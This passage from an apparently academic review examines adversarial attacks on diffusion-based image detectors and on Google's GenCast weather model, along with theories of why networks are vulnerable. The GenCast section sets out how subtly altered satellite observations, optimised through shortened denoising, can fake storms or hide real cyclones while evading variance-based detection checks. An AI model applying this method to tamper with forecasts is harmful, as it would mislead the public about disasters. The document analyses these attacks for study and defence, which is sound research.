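A perturbation can raise the error by moving the code, but the error may also rise because the decoder fails to reproduce the perturbation, even if the code hardly moves. Ordinary noise and blur also lowered the AUC, though they generally had to change the picture more. The experiment does not separate these effects.

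RDD has an optional second score, which measures how well a denoiser can process the code. On 100 Midjourney pictures, this score performed near chance without an attack but improved as the perturbation grew, presumably because the codes moved away from those the denoiser was trained on. It helped considerably against the latent attack but much less against the pixel attack. Neither attack was designed to fool this score, so an adaptive attack might remove the benefit.

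Perturbations made against the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or Flux also misled detectors that used the other two. These attacks transferred even though cloaks failed on unfamiliar editors, because they need to do less damage. A cloak has to ruin an edit visibly, while a detector compares small errors, so even a weak effect on another autoencoder can make a generated picture score like a photograph.

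## GenCast, a weather model misled by altered observations

GenCast is a weather forecasting model from Google that applies diffusion to the state of the atmosphere, which consists of the temperature, wind, pressure and other variables at each point of a global grid. At one-degree spacing, the grid has 65,160 points and a state has more than 5 million values.

To forecast the weather 12 hours ahead, GenCast takes the two latest states, Xᵗ⁻¹ and Xᵗ, and a field of random noise, Z₀. Its denoiser turns the noise into the next state in about 40 steps:

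Zᵢ₊₁ = d(Xᵗ⁻¹, Xᵗ, Zᵢ, σᵢ, σᵢ₊₁)

Here σᵢ is the noise level at step i. The program then uses the finished forecast as the latest state and repeats the process, so a two-day forecast takes four rounds. Different random noise gives a different forecast, and forecasters compare several forecasts to judge how uncertain the weather is.

Nobody measures the weather at every grid point, so weather services estimate its current state from land stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and satellites. In this process, called data assimilation, they look for a state that fits both the new observations and a short forecast from earlier ones. Satellites operated by many countries supply about 90 per cent of the data. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, point out that a hostile operator, or someone who breaks into a ground station, could therefore alter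 the input. A single satellite in polar orbit covers the whole planet about every 12 hours. Weather services check incoming data for errors, but natural measurement noise can hide small changes. The weights of leading AI weather models are usually public, so an attacker can also compute gradients.

### Optimising through repeated denoising

Imgrund and colleagues perturbed both input states to produce a chosen forecast for two days later. To fake a storm over London, for example, they raised the lowest predicted wind speed in a box around the city.

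An exact gradient would have to pass through four forecasts of 40 denoising steps each, or 160 runs of the network. Earlier attacks on diffusion models, including the AdvDM cloak, instead use a single denoising step at a random noise level. This works poorly for GenCast because at a low noise level the forecast is nearly finished and can change only slightly, while at a high level it can change a lot but the result depends heavily on the random noise.

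The new attack uses a short version of the whole process:

1. Divide the noise levels into a high and a low range, and draw one level from each.
2. Start from random noise at the high level, denoise to the low level, and then denoise to zero.
3. Use the result as the next state, and repeat until the forecast reaches the target time.
4. Follow the gradient back through these eight runs of the network and update the perturbation.
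5. Shift the perturbation of each variable so that its mean is zero, and shrink it if its standard deviation exceeds the limit.

The attack makes 50 such updates, with new noise each time. When it used the single-step approximation instead, its effect was only 59 per cent as large on wind speed, 72 per cent on temperature and 34 per cent on precipitation.

### How small the changes were

Imgrund and colleagues let the perturbation add at most 0.25 per cent to the natural noise, which they measured by the background error, the typical difference between a short forecast and the state that data assimilation later produces. About 100 satellites supply data to ECMWF, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, so the researchers reasoned that an average satellite accounts for more than 1 per cent of the observation error and could easily hide such an increase.

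The perturbation is larger than 0.25 per cent of the noise, because the variances of independent errors add. If the natural error has a standard deviation of 1, a perturbation with a standard deviation of 0.07 raises the total to √(1 + 0.07²), or about 1.0025. The limit restricts the size of the changes rather than the number of values changed, although the paper's abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements.

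The main test used 100 places chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, each with a random date in 2022. A forecast counted as extreme if it differed from normal by more than a threshold based on the 99th percentile of yearly maximum deviations. The last column of the table gives the chance of detecting an attack just strong enough to reach that threshold.

| Target | Noise increase needed for an extreme forecast | Average change at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
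|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Precipitation over 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

An average wind of 30.7 metres per second over 12 hours is comparable to the peak winds of a weak hurricane. AdvDM never reached the extreme threshold for any of the three variables within the limit.

The attack could also hide real disasters. For each of three past events, Imgrund and colleagues altered the observations from two and a half days before the peak. For Cyclone Amphan in 2020, the new forecast showed no rain in the target region, and its earlier steps showed a plausible course in which the storm rained itself out over the ocean. For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the predicted landfall moved away from New Orleans. For the European heat wave of 2006, the forecast temperatures around the North Sea fell to between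 5 and 10 °C, which a forecaster would probably notice.

These experiments altered the assimilated state directly. A real attacker would control only some of the observations, and assimilation would blend those with the others and might distort the attacker's pattern. The attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones.

### The detection test

Imgrund and colleagues estimated the chance of detection with a chi-square test, which checks whether the total variance of the errors is higher than expected. They gave the defender an unrealistic advantage by assuming that the natural variance is constant and known exactly. Even so, the test caught at most about 3 per cent of the attacks. It would have caught more than 99 per cent of AdvDM's attacks, because AdvDM needs much larger changes to produce an extreme forecast.

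These conditions are ideal only for a test that ignores the pattern of the errors. A perturbation of about 4 per cent of the natural standard deviation raises the noise by 0.08 per cent. If errors at different points are independent, such a perturbation over 5 million values is about 90 times as long as the natural error's typical component in the same direction. Real errors are correlated, so the true ratio is probably different. The defender also doesn't know the pattern in advance, but a defender with the same model could compute likely attack patterns and search for them.

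### Why the denoiser did not protect the forecast

GenCast works directly on grid values, without a separately trained autoencoder, much as a pixel-space diffusion model works on pixels. Pixel-space models resisted most attacks on image editing, but in those attacks the attacker altered the picture being denoised, and the editing process covered the alteration with fresh noise.

GenCast adds noise only to the state it is generating. The altered observations are its conditioning, the information that guides what the denoiser generates, and the denoiser receives them without added noise at every step. So the claim that diffusion models without an encoder are hard to attack applies to the noisy input, not to the conditioning. Repeated forecasting can also amplify errors. If each 12-hour forecast doubles an error, the error is 16 times as large after two days.

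Unlike an image denoiser, a weather model also can't ignore faint patterns in its input, because some small changes in the atmosphere alter the weather.

### Steep directions in the real atmosphere

A faint pattern added to a photograph of a kitten doesn't change the kitten, so a large change in an encoder's output is an error. The atmosphere, however, is chaotic, and a small difference today can lead to a different storm track in a few days. If a small change to the input in some direction greatly alters a weather model's forecast, that may therefore reflect the atmosphere's real sensitivity or an artefact of training.

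Weather forecasters were computing steep directions long before anyone attacked a neural network. Winkler and Denhard (2025) give the mathematics in *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction*. Let δ₀ be a small error in the starting state, and let A be the matrix that approximates how the model carries that error forward, so the later error is Aδ₀. The error grows most when δ₀ points along the leading singular vector of A. AᵀA is the same pullback metric as before, with a forecast in place of an encoder.

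ECMWF has used singular vectors since late 1992, according to *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System* (2018). It adds them to the starting state so that its set of forecasts covers the errors that would matter most. The singular vectors depend on how one measures the size of δ₀, and the natural measure accounts for which errors are likely in the estimated state. The limit in the GenCast attack does this only in part, because it scales each variable separately but ignores correlations between neighbouring points. The attack can therefore use patterns that natural errors rarely form.

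### Running a physical model on the same input

Physical models calculate the weather from equations of motion and heat instead of learning it from past data. If a physical model run on the altered state also predicts a hurricane, the attacker has probably found a real instability, but if it predicts ordinary weather, GenCast's response is probably an artefact. Random perturbations of the same size would show how much the forecast changes when no attacker chooses the alterations.

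Comparing an AI forecast with one from a physical model can expose an attack that exploits an artefact of the AI model. If the attack exploits a real sensitivity of the atmosphere, the same false observations would mislead both models. ECMWF has run an AI model alongside its physical one since February 2025, according to *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026).

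Imgrund and colleagues discuss using physical models as a cross-check but did not run one on their altered states. We can't tell from the size of the effect alone whether GenCast's response is realistic, because even a realistic model may respond strongly to an error in the direction to which it is most sensitive.

Researchers have made related comparisons for other models. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, worked with FuXi, an AI weather model. For 12 tropical cyclones, they searched for the starting error that would most change the forecast around the storm five days later:

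maximise ‖M(X₀ + x₀) − M(X₀)‖, subject to ‖x₀‖ ≤ δ

where M is the forecast model, X₀ the original state and x₀ the perturbation. This has the same form as an untargeted latent attack. They then added the perturbations to the starting state of WRF, a physical model. There too, the optimised perturbations grew more than random noise or typical forecast errors did. For Typhoon Chanthu, they shifted the predicted track by more than 1,400 kilometres in both models.

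This is good evidence that AI models learn some real instabilities. But Pu and colleagues removed detail finer than about 200 kilometres from the gradient and did not perturb moisture, which AI models handle less well. The GenCast attack had no such filter, so its perturbations may be less realistic.

*Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) compared gradients from an AI model and a physical model. The gradients showed which changes in the starting state would most strengthen the winds of Cyclone Xynthia, a storm that hit western Europe in 2010. Both models were sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture. The AI model was also sensitive to conditions high in the atmosphere, and the researchers knew of no physical reason for this.

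Two weather models differ in many ways, so a mismatch between their gradients is hard to interpret. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this problem by using a simulation of fluid heated from below. They trained four networks on it and compared the networks' gradients with exact gradients from the same simulation, using cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match.

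| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Average cosine similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 |

All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12 per cent, but the second most accurate had gradients no better than the least accurate's. GenCast's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that its steep directions are real.

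Testing a perturbation on another AI model is easier but less conclusive. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted starting states to make forecasts by GraphCast, another Google model, more accurate. Four days into the forecast, the adjustments reduced GraphCast's error by 62 per cent, but they reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, by only 21 per cent. Vonich and Hakim conclude that the adjustments partly corrected the starting state and partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. Differences in the models' inputs and resolution may also have reduced the benefit to Pangu-Weather. Both models learned from the same historical dataset, so even a perturbation that works on both could exploit a shared artefact.

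### Searching for plausible perturbations

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) used GenCast to look for small changes to the atmosphere that might reduce extreme rain. They wanted changes that could work in the real world, so a change that reduced rain only in the model's forecast would be useless to them.

While GenCast generates the next state, their method nudges each partly denoised estimate in the direction that reduces later rainfall, instead of optimising the perturbation directly. The perturbation is the difference between the guided state and the one GenCast would otherwise have produced. Because GenCast keeps denoising the estimate after each nudge, the result should stay closer to states that are likely under the model.

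In tests on 219 extreme rain events from 2022, a version of the attack by Imgrund and colleagues removed 95 per cent of the predicted rain in the target region. Guidance removed between 31 and 85 per cent, depending on its strength, but changed the forecast elsewhere much less than the attack did. In the published examples, guidance moved some of the rain to neighbouring areas, while the attack often made the rain vanish.

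Ueyama and colleagues then compared the plausibility of the perturbations in three ways:

- **Height:** The attack made its largest changes high in the atmosphere, although heavy rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers. Guidance concentrated its changes in those layers.
- **Internal representations:** Under the attack, the activations inside GenCast's denoiser moved further from those for real weather data.
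- **Transfer:** In three examples on GraphCast, the attack reduced rain in India and Brazil but not sufficiently in Japan. Guidance worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan.

The height comparison is the best evidence that the attack exploits artefacts, because it relies on knowledge from outside the models. Its result also resembles the unexplained high-altitude signal in the Xynthia study. The comparison of internal representations is inherently biased towards guidance, which uses GenCast's own estimate of likely weather. The guided perturbations were also smaller at every strength tested, which alone could make them look more natural. The attack's partial success on GraphCast suggests that the attack doesn't rely only on quirks of GenCast.

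Ueyama and colleagues left the test with a physical model to future work. They warn that it isn't straightforward, because such a model needs a starting state in which wind, temperature and pressure are in balance. A perturbation that upsets this balance may die out quickly. Differences in input preparation between the two kinds of model could also affect the result.

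## The size of the region a network accepts as a concept

The attacks described so far look for a damaging change near one input. A more general explanation considers the set of all inputs that a network would accept as, say, a cat. If this set passes close to every possible picture, a small change to any picture can make the network accept it as a cat. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) developed this idea in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied image classifiers and CLIP, a model that compares images with text, but not autoencoders or diffusion models.

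### Sampling the accepted inputs

Salvatore's group calls this set a perceptual manifold and defines it as

PM(c) = {x : p(c|x) > 0.9}

where p(c|x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for image x, and every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

A program collects samples by starting from an image of random noise and following the gradient, much as projected gradient descent does, until the probability of the class passes 0.9. For CIFAR-10, the researchers repeated this up to a million times per class. They then estimated the dimension of the set in two ways.

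The participation ratio (PR) measures how many directions the samples spread along:

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

Here the λⱼ are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which give the variance along perpendicular directions. Equal variance in ten directions and none elsewhere gives 10. Variances of 9 and 1 give about 1.2, because 90% of the variance lies along one direction.

The two-nearest-neighbour method (2NN) estimates dimension by comparing each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second distance is more than μ times the first with probability μ⁻ᵈ. For μ = 1.1, that probability is 0.91 in one dimension and 0.15 in twenty. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with d, and with too few samples the estimate is too low. The 2NN figures for the networks are therefore lower bounds.

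| Model | Values per image | Accepted set: PR | Accepted set: 2NN | Photographs: PR | Photographs: 2NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 | about 10 | about 20 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | at least 412 | 10–11 | 21–23 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | – | about 20 | – |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 | about 20 | about 45 |

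CLIP has no fixed classes, so the researchers accepted an image if its cosine similarity with a text such as "a photo of a bedroom" was at least 0.6. The set of accepted images had about the same dimension when the prompt was random letters, and the samples for every prompt looked like noise. Real photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description of their subject, so the accepted set leaves out most photographs of the thing described.

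Salvatore and colleagues also compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers by their robust accuracy, the share of test images they classify correctly under attack with a budget of 8/255. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional sets. The most robust ones had a PR of about 250, still far above the 10 or so for photographs. In one network with a robust accuracy of 71 per cent, a few samples looked like real horses, dogs and deer, and the sets for those classes had PRs between 80 and 140. In another network, with a robust accuracy of 43 per cent, the PRs ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of the samples were recognisable.

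### From dimension to distance

A simple model shows why a set of higher dimension should be easier to reach. Replace the accepted set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid, centred at a random point of the D-dimensional cube of possible images. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is then about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the gap between the point and the centre has a variance of 1/6. The ellipsoid has no width in D − d directions, so nothing closes the gap there, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid closes the gap if it is large enough.

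For CIFAR-10, the first term falls from 512 to 2 as d rises from 0 to 3,060. In a simulation with radii between 6 and 30, the total fell from about 500 to about 50. The formula gives only about 13 at the upper end, probably because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and so ignores its narrow directions.

A squared distance of 50 is a length of about 7, while a budget of 8/255 allows an l2 length of at most 1.7 on these images. The model therefore makes the link between dimension and distance plausible, but a random point is still too far from the accepted set for an attacker with that budget. Distances varied more in the real networks. The squared distance from random noise to the accepted set was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Searches starting from photographs covered slightly shorter distances.

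### What the estimates measure

Strictly speaking, the accepted set has all 3,072 dimensions for each of these networks, because if the probability of "cat" is above 0.9 for some image, a small enough change in any direction keeps it above 0.9. The same is true for people, who still see a cat in a photograph with faint speckle added. The estimates measure how widely the samples spread, and a collection of photographs doesn't cover everything that people would accept. The contrast between 3,060 and 10 therefore exaggerates the gap between networks and people, although people wouldn't call random noise a cat.

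The sampling method also affects the measured dimension. The search stops at the first acceptable image, so if the accepted set lies close to the starting point, the sample is still mostly starting noise. A million images of pure noise would have an estimated PR of about 3,063, almost exactly the WideResNet's figure. At ImageNet size the estimate would be about 131,000, close to ResNet-50's. For these networks, the high dimension largely reflects the fact that nearly every noise image lies close to the accepted set. The correlation between dimension and distance is therefore not independent support for the theory, because both depend on how far the search moves from the starting noise.

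The fixed threshold of 0.9 is another problem because it excludes many ordinary images from a robust network's set. Standard networks are often at least 95 per cent confident on CIFAR-10 images that they classify correctly, whereas robust networks are only 60 to 70 per cent confident. The threshold may therefore account for part of the fall from 3,060 to 250.

The results from 18 networks also do not establish that a smaller accepted set makes a network more robust. Adversarial training, the dominant defence, could separately shrink the set and increase robustness. None of the networks was explicitly trained to lower the dimension of its accepted set. To test for a causal effect, an experiment would have to lower that dimension directly and then measure robustness.

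Dimension is also an imperfect proxy for volume. A cube with half the side length of the image space has a PR of 3,072 but fills only about one part in 10⁹²⁵ of it. Shrinking a set uniformly doesn't change its PR, but it moves the set further from most images.

An earlier method, from *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), starts from a training image of another class instead of noise. It takes a random flat slice through that image and searches the slice for an image of the target class. Two flat spaces usually meet if their dimensions add up to at least the dimension of the surrounding space. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, so if slices of 60 dimensions are just large enough, the set of target-class images has an effective dimension of about 3,072 − 60 = 3,012. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the effective dimension was above 3,000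 for all ten classes. This supports the claim that the sets are very large, although a slice also meets a set more easily when the set is close to the starting image.

Fort and colleagues found that more accurate networks, and those more robust to image corruption, accepted higher-dimensional sets, the reverse of the 2026 trend. The two results can be compatible, since resistance to corruption differs from resistance to a chosen perturbation. But they show that a better network does not always accept a lower-dimensional set.

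### Earlier explanations based on high dimension

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a network that had to tell which of two concentric spheres a point came from. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. The network classified 20 million random points without error. Yet a search confined to the inner sphere found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away from random starting points, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

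They proved that the average distance to the nearest error on such a sphere is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where μ is the error rate, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function used in the β-VAE bound. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1 per cent gives 0.10, and 0.1 per cent gives only 0.14. On a high-dimensional sphere, nearly all points lie close to any given equator. Even if all the errors sit together around one pole, the edge of that region is near most other points.

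On this dataset, a classifier can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that this is possible with a classifier that uses distances to the training points. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, while points on the outer sphere are further apart, and a small perturbation hardly changes either distance.

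On real images such as MNIST digits, a network's errors can lie much closer to the data than its error rate requires. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical region of errors that contained 1 per cent of MNIST digits but lay at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly concludes that the sphere bound probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

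Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit for data from a smooth generative model. Suppose a generator turns Gaussian codes with d coordinates into images and stretches no distance by more than a factor L. If no class covers more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose label a change of length η can alter is at least

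1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

At η = 2L, this is 83 per cent. A typical image, rescaled to match the codes, has a length of about √d. With L = 1, a change of length 2 is a fifth of the image's length when d = 100 and a fiftieth when d = 10,000.

The limit applies to any classifier, including human vision. If people are hard to fool, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional. Fawzi's group also compared the limit with real classifiers, using a 100-dimensional generator trained on CIFAR-10. The limit implied that changes of at most 10 per cent of an image's length could fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. Changes of 0.02 per cent were enough to fool a standard network, and 0.2 per cent was enough for an adversarially trained one. The limit therefore does not explain most of these networks' weakness.

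### Errors on and off the data manifold

An attacker who can leave the data manifold has more directions to choose from. In experiments by Fawzi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, fooling a standard network took changes about 30 times as large when every altered image had to come from the generator. Adversarial training reduced this ratio to about four, mainly by making unrestricted attacks harder. They also proved that a classifier can keep the ratio to at most two by first replacing each input with the nearest image the generator can produce.

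Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed a geometric reason for the difference. All photographs of cats and guacamole can be pictured as lying on a sheet of paper in the middle of a room. They argue that training produces a boundary between the classes that runs almost flat along the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the guacamole, rather than one that cuts through the sheet like a wall. A short step straight up or down is therefore enough to cross it. The space above and below the sheet is full of "pseudo-images", which the network labels as cats or guacamole although they resemble neither.

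In one experiment, an autoencoder approximated the image manifold, and projected gradient descent searched for adversarial examples along it. These attacks needed between 3.6 and 6.2 times the distance of unrestricted ones on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while attacks perpendicular to the manifold needed only 1 to 3 per cent more. The approximation was rough, since the autoencoder's reconstructions of CIFAR-10 images were further from the originals than the adversarial examples were. The distances are more convincing than the measured angles between the perturbations and the manifold, which are weak evidence because a random direction in so many dimensions is already nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface.

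Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, had one dataset with an exactly known manifold. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts by shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating them. For handwritten characters, clothes and faces, they trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. To find an on-manifold adversarial example, they perturbed an image's latent code and decoded the result:

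maximise loss(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no coordinate of ζ above 0.3 in size

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct label, and ζ is the change to the code z. The decoder for a class is meant to produce only that class, so changing the code should not change the correct label. These attacks thickened a letter or removed the tail of an 8, whereas ordinary attacks added noise-like patterns and moved images off the manifold in a direction almost perpendicular to it.

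Stutz's group then varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. With more data, the classifiers made fewer ordinary errors and resisted on-manifold attacks better, but ordinary attacks succeeded about as often. The group concluded that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, the mistakes a classifier makes on new data, and that off-manifold attacks exploit a separate weakness.

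The five explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | Source of the weakness | What should improve robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Even rare errors lie close to most points | Fewer ordinary errors |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Smooth, high-dimensional data | Flatter boundaries in latent space, up to a fixed limit |
| Shamir and colleagues | A boundary that runs along the manifold | Deeper dimples |
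| Stutz and colleagues | Off-manifold directions, plus ordinary errors | Adversarial training; more data helps only on the manifold |
| Salvatore and colleagues | Accepted sets that spread too widely | Lower-dimensional accepted sets |

The clearest disagreement is over whether reducing a network's ordinary errors also makes it robust to adversarial examples, and differences between the datasets may explain it. A sphere in 500 dimensions is 499-dimensional, so only one direction leads off it, and almost every attack is close to an on-manifold attack. The synthetic letters vary in only a few ways but have 784 pixels, so hundreds of directions lead off the manifold.

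The dimpled model and the 2026 measurements also conflict on adversarial training. In the model, adversarial training deepens the dimples but barely changes the boundary elsewhere. The measurements suggest that it changes the accepted set throughout image space, because searches from random noise have to travel much further in adversarially trained networks. Those networks are also less confident, which could explain some of the extra distance.

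### The counterpart in generative models

For an encoder, the corresponding set contains every input whose code lies close to a chosen code. This set is probably far larger than the set of inputs people would call alike, but this is an inference by analogy with the classifier results, because the experiments above measured accepted sets only for classifiers and CLIP.

Simple counting gives it some support. The image tokenizer TiTok compresses a picture of 1,572,864 bits into 1,664 bits, so an average of 2 to the power of 1,571,200 possible pictures share each code. Changing every value of one picture by up to 8 brightness steps, which people hardly notice, gives only about 2 to the power of 804,000 pictures. But the first number is an average over all possible pictures, most of which are noise. If the noise shared relatively few codes, the codes of ordinary photographs could cover far fewer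 pictures than the average.

Some attacks have found members of these sets. The Type I attacks on VAEs turned digits into meaningless patterns while leaving the reconstructions nearly unchanged, and Madden and colleagues made unrelated pictures compress to identical files. CLIP provides the most direct evidence because it is also an encoder. However, it has no decoder, and the threshold was far above the scores of real photographs.

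Searching a VAE's latent space gives less direct evidence. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) used a VAE with two encoders to look for adversarial examples that keep an image's meaning. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searched the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. The method encodes a photograph, adjusts its code to raise a classifier's error, and decodes the result, with a penalty on pixel changes above 16/255.

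Images made against the ResNet-50 classifier fooled nine classifiers (including ResNet-50) an average of 89.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.4 per cent for the best competing attack. After purification with DiffPure, they still succeeded 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 35.5 per cent. The changes were mostly smooth, large-scale patterns, which a purifier can't easily separate from real content.

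The changes were also large. The reported image quality corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps, more than the nominal limit of 16, and encoding and decoding alone accounted for about 13. Eight people judged only 19 per cent of the altered images to be originals, compared with 91.5 per cent of untouched ones. Shaar and colleagues show that a decoder trained on natural images can produce pictures that mislead many classifiers. Their results provide little evidence about which inputs the encoder confuses, because the attack did not target the encoder.

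An encoder can map a very large set of inputs to each code without that set lying close to other images. Suppose a linear encoder keeps 50 of 784 perpendicular directions and ignores the rest. The inputs that share a code then form a 734-dimensional set, whichever directions the encoder keeps. To give one image the code of another, an attacker has to make the first match the second along those 50 directions. If natural images typically differ by 1 along each, this takes a change of length about 7. If they differ by only 0.01, a change of about 0.07 is enough. To give its codes the same spread in the second case, the encoder would have to stretch the directions it keeps strongly, as the linear flow does.
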